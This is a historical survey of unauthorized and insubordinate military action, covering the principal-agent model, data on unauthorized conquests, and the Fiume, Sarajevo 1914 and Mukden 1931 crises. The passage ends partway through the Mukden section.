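# Unauthorized and insubordinate military action in historical crises

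## What unauthorized military action is, why it happens and what a rival must judge

Unauthorized military action is the use or movement of armed force without the approval of the government entitled to decide on it. In April 1983, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari took several islands in Lake Chad from Chad, against the orders of Nigeria's civilian president, Shehu Shagari. The Chadians could not tell from watching the troops that Shagari had not sent them. Nicholas Anderson, a political scientist, mentions the episode in *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025), a study of conquests that began without the knowledge or consent of the conquering state's leaders.

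### Five acts that look alike from outside

The plainest kind of unauthorized action is insubordination, in which an officer knowingly defies an order or policy. Buhari's seizure of the islands is an example.

Often there is no order to disobey, and the commander on the spot uses his own judgement. French colonial forces, for example, invaded German Cameroon in the opening months of the First World War without orders from Paris. When instructions are vague, whether a commander has disobeyed them depends on how one reads them. General Mikhail Chernyaev's capture of Tashkent in 1865 was long regarded as outright disobedience, and Anderson counts it among the unauthorized conquests. But there is a good case that Chernyaev's instructions were simply ambiguous, and that the War Ministry in St Petersburg knew so little of the region's geography that it expected him to find a "natural frontier"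 there.

Standing orders are rules issued in advance under which forces act without asking again. An act under such a rule is authorized, even if the leader who must answer for it has forgotten the rule or never heard of it. *The Two Faces of American Power* (2009), a study of communication between soldiers and politicians in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, warns politicians not to underestimate these orders. It takes up Graham Allison's earlier organizational model, in which a state's acts are the output of large organizations such as a navy or a foreign ministry. Leaders can give these organizations only general instructions, and the organizations follow their own routines for the rest. Leaders also depend on them to learn what is happening and what the options are, so a president may learn of a routine only when its result is in the newspapers.

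An accident happens without anyone deciding on it, as when a pilot loses his way or a crew misreads a chart. A deniable action is an operation that a government ordered or supported but disguised as the work of others. It can pass for a mutiny as easily as for a navigational error.

In each of these situations, the government is likely to begin by denying that it ordered the act. The denial is true after a mutiny or an accident and a lie after a deniable operation. If the act followed a standing order that the government had forgotten, the denial is sincere but technically wrong.

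### What delegation costs

No government can decide everything from the capital, so it delegates. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes the trade-off: narrowing an agent's discretion limits his ability to act against his principal's interests, but it also makes his decisions less responsive to circumstances. In the standard economic model, both want a stronger response as the situation grows more serious, but the agent always wants a somewhat stronger one than the principal does.

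Let *s* be the amount of force the capital would choose if it knew everything the officer knows. The officer prefers *s* + *b*, where *b* is his bias, and the capital's loss is the square of the difference between *s* and the force he uses. If he is free to choose, the loss is always *b*². Suppose the capital instead fixes the response in advance, at the middle of a range of width *w* in which *s* might fall. The loss is then zero if *s* is at the middle of the range and (*w*/2)² if it is at either end. Letting the officer choose therefore gives a smaller worst-case loss than a fixed order whenever *b* is less than half of *w*. With a bias of 2 and a range of 10, the loss is 4 if the officer chooses and up to 25 under a fixed order.

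The principal-agent model of delegation explains why sensible governments give their officers considerable discretion. It does not explain insubordination, because the agent in the model stays within the limits the principal sets, and unauthorized action begins when an officer exceeds those limits.

### Why the limits fail

Anderson treats unauthorized conquest as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf but has different goals and knows more about the situation. Both conditions are necessary, because a general who shared the cabinet's goals would do no harm by knowing more, and a fully informed cabinet could stop one who didn't.

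Ministers and frontier commanders have different aims largely because of their positions. Ministers are responsible for the whole state, including its trade and its relations with other powers. A frontier commander is responsible for one stretch of territory and faces its dangers daily, so he tends to want quick and forceful action where ministers would rather wait. Andrew Jackson seized Spanish Florida as a general in 1818 without authority from Washington, but as president in 1836 and 1837 he passed up the chance to acquire Texas because a war with Mexico looked likely.

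Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that many seizures of small territories since 1945 originated with officers seeking promotion or political office, especially in states where the military holds political power. This would explain why states have fought wars over small pieces of land whose material or ethnic value cannot account for the effort.

The officer also knows more than the minister. In 1850 the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin to Russia on his own initiative, when the government in St Petersburg had to wait at least five months for a reply to its messages to him. Michael Hicks Beach, Britain's colonial secretary, wrote of his agent in southern Africa shortly before that agent conquered Zululand in 1879: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." But a telegraph removes only the delay. The officer still writes the reports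 ministers rely on, and he can slant them to make action look unavoidable. He can also ignore his instructions, and Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought France's war in Algeria, recommended burning them to avoid the temptation to read them.

Differing aims and unequal knowledge lead to moral hazard, economists' term for the tendency to take larger risks when someone else bears the consequences. A commander who expects his government to support him whatever he does has less reason to hold back.

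The textbook remedies work badly here. A government can try to select obedient people, but empires had too many posts to fill, many of them remote and without prestige, to be choosy. It can threaten punishment, but the threat is empty once the press and politicians have made the offender a hero. It can also monitor people more closely, but this was nearly impossible when orders went by ship, and it remains hard where the government depends on the army for news and the constitution puts the army outside the cabinet's control.

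### Why governments keep what they did not order

When ministers hear of a seizure, they already face a fait accompli, a change made by force before others can prevent it. They must either accept it or bear the consequences of reversing it. The term usually describes something one state does to another, but here an officer has also done it to his own government. Adoption is the government's later acceptance of the act as its own, either by approving it or by keeping the gains. Anderson gives several reasons why adoption is so common.

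When an officer seizes territory without authorization, the money and lives needed to take it are already spent by the time ministers decide whether to keep it. Ministers who would never have agreed to the whole undertaking now weigh only the burden of governing the territory against the waste of handing it back. The public may also be celebrating the conquest, and cabinet members who dislike it may keep quiet for fear of looking unpatriotic. Agents have known how to exploit a government's reluctance to back out. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel obliged to rescue them if things went wrong.

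National honour can also lead a government to accept an unauthorized conquest. When Tsar Nicholas I learned of the annexation of the Amur basin, he declared that where the Russian flag had once been raised, it must never be lowered. Leaders may also adopt a general's action quickly to avoid embarrassment, since quarrelling with him would show publicly that they had lost control of him. They then have an incentive to distort or destroy the evidence, which is one reason to think historians miss some cases.

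Governments most often reject territory seized without authorization because they fear economic isolation, war with a strong regional state, or conflict with another great power. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881, after occupying it for nearly ten years, because its leaders feared war. Kaiser Wilhelm II gave up Carl Peters's unauthorized annexations in Kenya and Uganda in 1890 to avoid a conflict with Britain. Five years earlier, when no rival seemed likely to object, Bismarck had kept the territory Peters took in East Africa.

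Governments also run such risks for conquests they choose themselves. Anderson answers that they then pick the time and prepare for the consequences, whereas they have done neither when an unauthorized seizure happens. The argument depends on leaders usually judging the danger correctly, and sometimes they do not. In 1883 French ministers adopted the seizure of Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, believing that China would stay out, and war with China followed. Leaders also sometimes refuse a seizure for reasons other than fear. Grover Cleveland turned down Hawaii in 1893, after a coup that the American consular official there had helped to arrange, because he did not want it.

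### How often it happens

Anderson's data cover 258 successful expansions by nine great powers between 1816 and 2014. To qualify, an acquisition had to be coercive and meant to last, and the territory had to be foreign and either inhabited or claimed by someone else. Anderson classified an acquisition as intentional if the head of government or a responsible minister had ordered or approved it beforehand. It counted as "inadvertent" if a primary source, or at least two secondary ones, showed that none of them had. "Inadvertent" is Anderson's term for unauthorized expansion in which the government then kept the territory.

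Of the 251 cases with enough evidence to judge, 55 (22 percent) were unauthorized. Britain accounts for 20 of them and France for 19. The earliest date from 1818, and the last is Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which was complete in 1932.

These cases differ from the rest in geopolitical risk and in whether the territory had a telegraph station at the time, a proxy for the capital's ability to control its agents. A territory carried geopolitical risk if it belonged to, bordered or was allied with another great power, was protected by a treaty with one, or belonged to a strong regional state.

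| Circumstance | Share unauthorized where present | Share unauthorized where absent | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% | 38% | 30 points | 23 points |
| High geopolitical risk | 9% | 32% | 23 points | 14 points |

The last column comes from a linear probability model, a regression that estimates how much each factor changes the probability of an outcome when the others are held fixed. The coefficients are −0.234 for the telegraph and −0.140 for risk, with standard errors of 0.074 and 0.055. The controls include the year, the distance from the capital, whether a wider war was under way, and the expanding state's power, institutions and type of regime. None of them is statistically significant. The year and the distance are the most important controls because telegraph lines spread over time and reached nearby places first. Without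 them, the telegraph's estimated effect might have reflected the year or the distance instead.

The telegraph result held up in every check that Anderson reports. But the result for risk is no longer statistically significant once the model controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorized cases took place.

A larger problem, which Anderson acknowledges, is that the data contain only successes. They omit seizures that failed on the ground or that the capital disowned, because such episodes leave few traces in the archives. Anderson suspects that this hides more unauthorized attempts than intended ones, since an officer acting alone is more likely to lack troops or a proper plan, and his government may be unwilling to keep the territory. The omission distorts the figure for risk most. If fear of rivals makes governments hand territory back, unauthorized seizures in dangerous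 places will be scarce in the data however often officers attempt them. The 9 percent therefore mainly reflects what governments are willing to keep, and is a poor guide to how officers behave in a crisis between great powers.

The telegraph did not end unauthorized expansion. Ten of the 55 cases occurred in territories that had a telegraph station. Manchuria was one, and six others were seizures of German colonies during the First World War, when Anderson suggests the confusion of war may have loosened control. Conversely, governments carried out 75 intentional expansions into places without a telegraph.

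Great powers have seldom taken territory by force since 1945, but smaller seizures have continued, including unauthorized ones. Anderson cites data from Altman and Lee in which soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors in roughly one in five attempts at conquest since 1950. In 1984 the Thai army's commander apparently ordered the capture of disputed villages on the border with Laos without the prime minister's approval. In 1995 Ecuadorian troops helped start a war with Peru by occupying positions their president had not authorized. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and is not limited to successes. According to the Dickey Center's notice of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman finds that most conquest today takes the form of small, quick faits accomplis, and that miscalculated ones have set off many of the wars since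 1945.

### Fiume, 1919–20: a government refuses the gift

Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, was an Adriatic port of about 50,000 people. Italy wanted it after the First World War, but the American president, Woodrow Wilson, refused to let Italy have it. Italian, British, French and American troops held the city jointly. Italy's prime minister, Francesco Nitti, hoped to get it by negotiation and repeatedly reminded his generals in the region to avoid anything rash. His hold on them was weak because the army was loyal to the king, and rapid demobilization, with lower pay and no promotions, had left many officers resentful of the politicians.

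On the night of 11 September 1919 Gabriele D'Annunzio, Italy's most famous poet and a veteran of the First World War, set out for Fiume with 186 soldiers. Troops along the road had orders to stop him, by gunfire if necessary, but most of them cheered and many joined him. He reached the city the next morning with 2,000 to 2,500 men, and the Italian commander there let him in. That evening he proclaimed the city's annexation to Italy.

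Nitti's government was under strong pressure to adopt the seizure as its own. No one had died in it, the newspapers made D'Annunzio a folk hero, and much of the army approved. Nitti thought at first that it might improve his bargaining position with the Allies. But Wilson did not give way, and Italy owed its allies the equivalent of $3.5 billion and depended on further American credit. Nitti condemned the seizure in parliament on 13 September, and five days later his cabinet ordered a blockade. Within days he softened it because he feared a popular backlash, and deserters kept slipping through until D'Annunzio commanded as many as 9,000 men.

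The Italian government could not reverse the seizure of Fiume until domestic politics were more favorable. In the elections of November 1919 the nationalists won only a few seats. A year later Nitti's successor, Giovanni Giolitti, signed the Treaty of Rapallo with Yugoslavia, which made Fiume an independent state. When D'Annunzio refused to leave, Giolitti sent in the army and navy on Christmas Eve 1920, a date he chose because few people would be reading the papers. Each side suffered a few dozen casualties. Two shells fired at D'Annunzio's palace by an Italian cruiser made him give in, and he left on 28 December. Nobody punished him, and he later lived in retirement at the government's expense.

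### What a rival must judge

*Was it ordered?* Rivals often wrongly assume that it was. Robert Jervis, a scholar of misperception whom Anderson quotes, observed that people tend to see the behaviour of other states as more centralized and planned than it is. When a government has a record of deniable operations, a rival may make the opposite error and mistake an ordered action for an unauthorized one. It is also hard to judge how far to believe such a government's denials. A rival can rarely be certain in time for it to be useful. Even with archives and long hindsight, Anderson could not settle the question in seven of the 258 cases.

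A government's truthful disavowal of an unauthorized action is weak evidence that it will reverse the action. Nitti's disavowal of the seizure of Fiume was true from the first day, but the reversal took fifteen months, during which the blockade leaked and the garrison grew. A government risks little by making a statement in parliament. A rival should be persuaded by a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because someone making the claim falsely would lose a lot by doing it, such as punishing the commander or giving the territory back. Giolitti's attack on Italian soldiers in Fiume was a costly signal, but by then nobody needed persuading that the government would reverse the seizure.

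A rival must judge whether the government can prevent another unauthorized act, and that depends heavily on what kind of act the first one was. If the act followed from a standing order, ministers can cancel the order once they remember it exists. An officer who filled a gap in his instructions may well obey once they are clear. But if a commander defied an explicit order and kept his post, a rival has little reason to rely on his government's promise that he will stay where he is, even if the promise is sincere.

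Troops under fire have to defend themselves whether or not the attack was authorized. Authorization matters more in deciding how hard to press the other government. Threats can only get ministers to do what is in their power, which is a reason to be patient with a government that has lost control of its army. Yet if Anderson is right that fear of foreign reaction is what makes governments refuse territory their forces have seized without orders, patience also deprives those ministers of their best argument at home for refusing it. British and American leaders understood within days of the 1931 attack in Manchuria that the cabinet in Tokyo had lost control, which probably softened their response, and Japan kept Manchuria. Wilson kept up the pressure on Nitti, and Italy gave up Fiume. But Wilson also controlled the credit on which Italy depended, and few governments have such leverage over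 a rival in a military crisis.

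## Sarajevo 1914: Serbian military intelligence and Austria-Hungary's ultimatum

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old student, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia. Princip was an Austro-Hungarian subject, but Serbian officers had armed him and Serbian frontier officials had helped him across the border. The Serbian government had not ordered the murder, but Austria-Hungary held it responsible and declared war on Serbia a month later. Within another week most of Europe's great powers were fighting.

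### The plot

Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia in 1908, angering Serbs who hoped to join it to Serbia. In 1911 a ring of Serbian officers founded Unification or Death, a secret society better known as the Black Hand. John Paul Newman (2016), in *Black Hand*, describes its members as concerned with both the Serbs under foreign rule and the politicians who ran Serbia. Their leader was Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis. He had led the officers who murdered Serbia's king and queen in 1903 and put a new dynasty on the throne. In 1913 he became head of intelligence on the army's general staff.

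Princip and two friends, Nedeljko Čabrinović and Trifko Grabež, were in Belgrade in the spring of 1914 when they read that the Archduke would visit Bosnia. They asked Milan Ciganović, a former guerrilla who worked for the Serbian railways, for weapons, and he took the request to Major Vojislav Tankosić, a founder of the Black Hand. Austrian investigators concluded that Ciganović and Tankosić supplied four Browning pistols and six grenades from the Serbian army's depot at Kragujevac, and that Ciganović taught Princip and his friends to use them in a forest outside Belgrade. Vienna set out these findings in an appendix to its ultimatum, reproduced in Project Rastko's *The Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia*. Vienna was not a neutral investigator, but Tankosić later confirmed to the journalist Luciano Magrini that he had provided the weapons and the training.

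The students left Belgrade on 28 May. A border guard captain at Šabac sent them on to a colleague at Loznica, whose sergeant led Princip and Grabež to an island in the Drina. They crossed into Bosnia with the weapons on the evening of 1 June, while Čabrinović crossed separately on Grabež's papers. In Sarajevo, Princip's former room-mate, Danilo Ilić, had recruited three more young men. On the day of the visit, Čabrinović's bomb bounced off the Archduke's car, and most of the others did nothing. Princip got his chance because nobody had told the Archduke's driver that the route had changed.

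### How far Apis was in charge

The fullest evidence against Apis is his own account. In 1917, under sentence of death for treason, he wrote to a Serbian military court that he had hired an agent, Rade Malobabić, to organize the assassination. In the extracts in Orton (2022), Apis says he expected Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. He saw the Archduke as the head of the war party in Vienna and thought the Archduke's death would remove or postpone the danger. He says he decided only after the Russian military attaché, Viktor Artamonov, assured him that Russia would protect Serbia from an Austrian attack, and that he did not tell Artamonov why he was asking. If this is true, Apis risked a war because he expected Russian protection, and neither his own government nor Russia's had agreed to the risk.

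There are reasons to doubt the letter. Apis, a condemned man, may have hoped that a patriotic confession would save him, and he regularly burned his papers, so there is little to check it against. At their own trial, the students said they had thought of the plan themselves. Vladimir Dedijer's *The Road to Sarajevo* (1966) suggests that Apis had second thoughts in mid-June and sent a messenger to call off the killing, then sent Malobabić to put it back on.

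Newman has no doubt that the Black Hand masterminded the murder. Dušan Bataković argues in *Storm over Serbia* (2013) that the society had been defunct since 1913 and that by May 1914 Apis could find little support for his political schemes. They could both be right if a few officers were still using the society's old contacts. Either way, the operation was insubordinate. The government wanted time to recover after the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. The officers knew this because they had quarrelled bitterly with ministers over who should run the conquered territory.

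### What the prime minister knew

Nikola Pašić, the prime minister, probably heard of at least part of the plot in early June. The men who took the weapons through Bosnia belonged to Narodna Odbrana (National Defence), a patriotic society with a network there. They informed the society's president, who informed Pašić. In handwritten notes that Dedijer dated to about 5 June, Pašić recorded Tankosić's name and the nickname of one of the students. Ljuba Jovanović, one of his ministers, wrote in 1924 that Pašić had told the cabinet around the beginning of June that men were going to Sarajevo to kill the Archduke.

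Historians disagree about how much Pašić knew. Manfried Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War* (2014), considers it long proven that Pašić and some of his ministers knew what was happening, though the government as a whole did not. Newman allows only that the government may have had some prior knowledge. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), thinks that Ciganović may have informed Pašić. Clark's evidence is indirect, however, and Bataković considers his whole portrait of Serbia biased. Pašić's notes are better evidence than the memoir, because he wrote them before anyone had a reason to shift the blame.

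Pašić seems to have ordered the frontier posts to stop young Bosnians from crossing. If he learned of the plot only around 5 June, Princip had by then been in Bosnia for several days. Some of the officials who should have carried out the order had themselves taken the students across.

The Serbian envoy in Vienna also went to see Leon von Biliński, the finance minister, whose department administered Bosnia. According to Spartacus Educational's *Nikola Pasic*, they met on 5 June, and Biliński never passed the envoy's warning on to anyone who could have acted on it. The warning about the dangers of the visit seems to have been vague. A more precise one would have incriminated Serbian officers.

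After the murder, Pašić told Serbia's legations in a circular of 1 July that it was "absurd" to think Serbia had directly or indirectly inspired the crime. He added that Serbia could not have prevented it, because both assassins were Austrian subjects. The circular was printed in *The Serbian Blue Book* (1914), his government's selection of its own dispatches. His denial was true insofar as his government had not ordered the murder, but it concealed what he knew about Tankosić. After making it, he could hardly explain that he had tried to stop the plot and failed.

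### How Vienna read the murder

Without waiting for an inquiry, Count Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, told the German ambassador on 30 June that there was every sign of a conspiracy centred on Belgrade, according to the ambassador's telegrams in *Primary Documents: Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum*. *This Day In History* reports that he proposed a "final and fundamental reckoning with Serbia" to Emperor Franz Joseph the same day. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Germany's support.

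Other officials were more careful. In early July Baron Macchio of the foreign ministry assured the Serbian envoy that "nobody accuses the Kingdom of Serbia nor its Government", only the agitators. The police in Sarajevo had traced the plot to Tankosić and Ciganović but could not connect it to the authorities in Belgrade. Samuel Williamson explains in *Confrontation with Serbia* (1993) that this failure prompted the foreign ministry to send its legal counsellor, Friedrich von Wiesner, to Sarajevo on 10 July to re-examine the evidence.

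Wiesner telegraphed his conclusions on 13 July. He had found nothing to prove or even suggest that the Serbian government had been party to the murder, its preparation or the supply of weapons, and he saw reasons to rule this out. In the second part of the telegram, he reported that the conspirators had almost certainly decided on the murder in Belgrade, that Serbian officials had helped them prepare, and that the bombs came from the Serbian army's depot. He recommended tougher demands on Serbia.

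Later writers have tended to quote whichever part suits them. Rauchensteiner complains that the Yugoslav government circulated only the exculpatory passage after the war. Eric Vandenbroeck criticizes the historian Sean McMeekin for calling the report "welcome news" for Vienna without quoting that passage directly. Taken as a whole, the telegram was a fair account of the evidence Wiesner had, though he did not know about Pašić's notes.

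Vienna then stopped trying to establish who had ordered the assassination. In its note to Serbia, it accused the government of having "tolerated" hostile societies, a hostile press and officers' participation in subversion, and so of breaking a 1909 promise to live on neighbourly terms. Vienna's own lawyer had advised that the Serbian government was probably not complicit, but Berchtold went ahead regardless.

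### The demands about officers and the inquiry

Baron Giesl, Austria-Hungary's envoy in Belgrade, delivered the note at six in the evening on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Vienna had waited until the French president's visit to St Petersburg ended so that France and Russia could not easily coordinate their response. The following demands concerned Serbia's officers and the investigation. The answers come from Serbia's reply of 25 July, also printed in the Blue Book.

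| Vienna's demand | Serbia's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish a declaration regretting that Serbian officers took part in propaganda against Austria-Hungary | Agreed, with changes to the wording |
| Point 4: dismiss officers and officials guilty of such propaganda, whose names Vienna would supply | Agreed, if a judicial investigation proved them guilty; asked for the names and the facts |
| Point 5: let Austro-Hungarian officials help suppress the subversive movement inside Serbia | Called the demand unclear; would accept cooperation that respected international and criminal law |
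| Point 6: open a judicial inquiry into the plot, with Austro-Hungarian delegates taking part | Would hold the inquiry; refused the delegates as a breach of the constitution and of criminal procedure |
| Point 7: arrest Tankosić and Ciganović | Had ordered Tankosić's arrest; could not find Ciganović and had issued a warrant |
| Point 8: stop officials from helping to smuggle weapons; dismiss and punish the frontier officials who helped the assassins | Agreed |

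Some of these concessions were smaller than they looked. Vienna wanted Serbia to express regret that its officers had taken part in propaganda. Serbia offered to regret that they had done so "according to a communication" from Vienna, which repeated the allegation without admitting it was true. The failure to find Ciganović was also convenient. If he really was Pašić's informant, Pašić would especially not have wanted Austrian detectives to question him.

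The demands were also poorly targeted. Vienna did not name Apis, and it singled out Narodna Odbrana for dissolution without mentioning the Black Hand. Serbia could have met every demand and still kept Apis as chief of military intelligence, unless the inquiry under point 6 had led to him.

In its reply, Serbia offered to refer the dispute to the court at The Hague or to the great powers. Giesl had instructions to leave unless the answer was unconditionally positive, and he left Belgrade that evening. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

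### Whether Serbia could plead ignorance

One substantial argument for Vienna's policy is that a state that cannot control its officers loses the right to plead ignorance. Tankosić held a Serbian commission, the grenades came from a Serbian depot, and the students' guides were Serbian frontier officials. Only the Serbian government could lawfully arrest these men, and if it would not, Austria-Hungary had no one else to turn to. If ignorance were a complete excuse, ministers would also have a reason not to ask what their officers were doing. Modern law likewise holds a state responsible for officers who exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity.

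But a government can be responsible for an officer's crime without having ordered it. In that case, it owes its neighbour an investigation, punishment of the guilty, compensation and measures to prevent a repetition. Vienna was entitled to demand most of these, but that did not in itself give it the right to invade.

Pašić could not honestly claim ignorance, because he had heard of the plot. He could have pleaded weakness, since his own officials had not stopped it, but his conduct after the murder would still count against him. Rauchensteiner notes that people in Belgrade soon knew who had procured the weapons, yet the authorities acted against Tankosić and Ciganović only after the ultimatum arrived, nearly four weeks after the murder. Nitti, by comparison, ordered a blockade of Fiume within a week of its seizure.

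### Grievance and pretext

The suspicion that Vienna used the officers' guilt as a pretext rests largely on dates. Berchtold's office was already drafting a plan to isolate Serbia before the Archduke died. Berchtold proposed a reckoning with Serbia two days after the murder, and he had Germany's promise of support five days before Wiesner went to Sarajevo. The terms of the note also support this suspicion. *The ultimatum*, published by an Austrian history site, concludes that Vienna made its demands as unacceptable as possible, and Giesl's instructions meant that even a largely favourable answer would lead to a break in relations. *Austria-Hungary issues ultimatum to Serbia* (2009) describes a plan, worked out with the German foreign office, to force a war.

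Some evidence supports the other side. On 7 July the Serbian envoy in Vienna still thought the Austrians might treat the murder as an ordinary crime and ask for Serbia's help, and he expected them to decide after the inquiry. But he also reported that they felt bound to deal with Serbian agitation sooner or later, whether or not anyone proved that Belgrade was behind the murder.

Austria-Hungary had a real grievance. Serbian army officers had helped to kill the heir to its throne, after several years in which young nationalists had tried to kill Austro-Hungarian officials. Berchtold could sincerely believe that Serbia was guilty and also want a war with it. "Pretext" is still a fair word because the findings made so little difference. When Wiesner reported that there was no case against the Serbian government, Vienna changed the charge and continued with the same policy.

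### The signal Serbia did not send

Pašić's best chance to send a costly signal came in the first days of July, before Germany had committed itself. He could have arrested Tankosić, removed Apis and published what he knew about the border crossing. As late as 25 July, he could have admitted the Austrian delegates to the inquiry. Any of these steps would have been more convincing than a circular to the legations.

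The demands were also dangerous for Pašić. Apis had already helped kill a king, and as recently as May 1914 the army faction had discussed a putsch in Serbian Macedonia. Pašić would have been arresting officers during an election campaign, at the demand of Serbia's main enemy, just when he might need the army to fight it. Austrian investigators might also have discovered that the frontier reports had reached him. The regent, Crown Prince Alexander, considered the demands "unnecessarily humiliating" and incompatible with Serbia's dignity as an independent state.

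Pašić may have overestimated the danger from the army. Bataković points out that prominent members of the Black Hand rejected the putsch and that Alexander backed the government. Serbia might also have conceded more under Russian pressure, since Alexander telegraphed the Tsar on 24 July that he would accept any demands the Tsar advised him to. But by then, probably no concession would have satisfied Berchtold. An early arrest had a better chance of influencing Berlin, whose support he needed.

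### The trial of Apis

Serbia eventually punished Apis. In December 1916, with the country under occupation and its government in exile, Alexander had him and his senior associates arrested. A military court tried them at Salonika in 1917, chiefly for plotting to murder Alexander, a charge Newman considers false. Orton links the arrests partly to a peace feeler from the new Austrian emperor, Karl, who had tentatively offered to restore the Serbian government if it could guarantee an end to subversion from Belgrade. Newman sees the trial mainly as the end of the long struggle between Serbia's politicians and its officers.

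Apis may have confessed to the Sarajevo plot in the hope of saving himself, but Pašić wrote to his envoy in London that after such an admission nobody could reprieve Apis. A firing squad shot Apis and two associates in June 1917, and the government pensioned off 59 other officers. In 1953 Serbia's supreme court retried the case and acquitted the defendants of plotting against Alexander. Yugoslavia's communist authorities published Apis's letter about Sarajevo the same year.

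## Mukden 1931: the Kwantung Army seizes Manchuria

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway outside Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as an excuse to attack. Within five months the army had conquered Manchuria, a region of 30 million people and nearly a million square kilometres. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered the attack and tried repeatedly to stop it from spreading.

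### An army outside the cabinet's control

Japan gained its foothold in Manchuria by defeating Russia in 1905. It took over the lease of the Liaodong Peninsula, which it called the Kwantung Leased Territory, and the 1,129-kilometre South Manchuria Railway. The Kwantung Army, about 10,400 strong in 1931, guarded both.

The Meiji constitution of 1889 put the army and navy under the emperor, not the cabinet or parliament. According to Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, the military also claimed a traditional "right of supreme command", which let staff officers in the field plan and carry out operations without civilian control. The army had to approve any war minister, so a prime minister could not simply appoint a more obedient one, and the cabinet could fall if the war minister resigned.

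The cabinet could telegraph Manchuria at any time, but most of its information from there came from the army. The Foreign Ministry's consulates had few staff and often relied on army sources, and the railway's managers sympathized with the officers.

The army had already shown that it could shield its officers from court-martial. In June 1928 a senior staff officer of the Kwantung Army arranged the murder of Zhang Zuolin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, by mining the railway under his train. The prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, had been working with Zhang, and he obtained the emperor's permission to court-martial the killers. According to *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal's 1948 judgment, the War Ministry encouraged the General Staff to object, the General Staff argued that a trial would expose military secrets, and army pressure helped to bring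 down Tanaka's cabinet in 1929. Zhang's son, Zhang Xueliang, took over Manchuria and allied himself with China's Nationalist government.

### The plan and the leaked warning

Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, a convert to Nichiren Buddhism, expected an apocalyptic war between Japan and the United States and wanted Manchuria's resources for it. His childhood friend Itagaki Seishiro joined him on the Kwantung Army's staff in 1929, and they began planning an invasion that summer. Because Zhang Xueliang had some 250,000 men and the Kwantung Army had no aircraft or mechanized units, Ishiwara and Itagaki counted on surprise. They also planned their operations so that each would set off the next, making the invasion hard to halt once it began. In May 1931 Ishiwara said that the army could, if necessary, stage a plot and "force the nation to go along".

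The plotters could not keep their plan secret. On 4 September the Foreign Ministry received a warning that young officers were plotting to "thrash the Chinese army". A week later Emperor Hirohito questioned the war minister, General Minami Jiro, about discipline, and Minami assured him that all was well. On 15 September the consul general in Mukden reported that the army was assembling troops and munitions. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, protested to Minami, who sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu of the General Staff to stop any plot.

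Tatekawa was a poor choice because, according to the tribunal, he had approved a plan for a military coup in Tokyo that March. Before he arrived, an accomplice at army headquarters cabled Itagaki: "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming; strike first to avoid implicating him." The conspirators brought the attack forward from 27 to 18 September.

Tatekawa reached Mukden that afternoon, and Itagaki gave him dinner at an inn. Tatekawa said that his superiors were worried about the conduct of the young officers, but he was tired from the journey, and Itagaki suggested discussing it in the morning. Tatekawa later told a friend that he had never wanted to interfere. He had listened to the firing from the inn and then slept soundly.

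### The night of 18 September

Shortly after 10 p.m., a Japanese lieutenant set off an explosive charge on the track near the barracks of one of Zhang's brigades, just north of Mukden. It did so little damage that the next train passed over the spot and arrived on time. Japanese soldiers claimed the Chinese had fired on them and called for reinforcements.

At 10:45 Morishima, an official at the Japanese consulate, found Itagaki at the army's intelligence office in Mukden and urged him to negotiate. Itagaki asked whether the consulate meant to interfere with the right of military command, and a major drew his sword and threatened to kill anyone who tried.

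At 11:30 Japanese troops attacked the barracks and the walled city. The barracks held as many as 10,000 men, but Zhang had ordered them not to use force against the Japanese. The Japanese fired out of the darkness into brightly lit buildings, and most of the Chinese soldiers fled. Two Japanese soldiers died and 22 were wounded. The Japanese said they had buried 320 Chinese soldiers, and about 75 policemen died in the city.

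The Kwantung Army's commander, General Honjo Shigeru, was in Port Arthur, at the southern end of the railway, and first heard of the fighting from a news agency about eleven. Soon after midnight his staff urged him to commit the whole army. He replied, "Yes, let it be done." From then on the troops were acting on their commander's orders, though Honjo had no approval from Tokyo. They went into action along some 400 miles of railway. By one in the afternoon of 19 September they held all of Mukden, and by three they had occupied Changchun, the railway's northern terminus.

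Minami knew of the fighting by about three in the morning. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, learned of it only when Minami telephoned him between six and seven.

During the night the Kwantung Army also asked the Japanese army in Korea for reinforcements, as the two had arranged. The Korea Army needed the emperor's sanction to operate outside Korea, but on 21 September a brigade of 4,000 men crossed the Yalu River into Manchuria without that sanction. The cabinet could have refused to fund the move, but it approved the money the next day, and the emperor's sanction followed. On 24 September the cabinet issued a statement, reproduced in the State Department's *90 years ago today* (1931), assuring foreign governments that the brigade did not take the garrison over the treaty limit.

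### Why the cabinet's orders failed

The cabinet met on the morning of 19 September and decided to contain the fighting. The emperor agreed, and Minami sent the order to the Kwantung Army that evening. On 23 September ministers forbade an advance into northern Manchuria, where the Soviet Union ran a railway and had routed Zhang's army two years earlier. They also feared economic isolation, since Japan's trade equaled about 35 percent of its national output. Wakatsuki warned in October that if Japan set up a separate regime in Manchuria, "the whole world will be our enemy".

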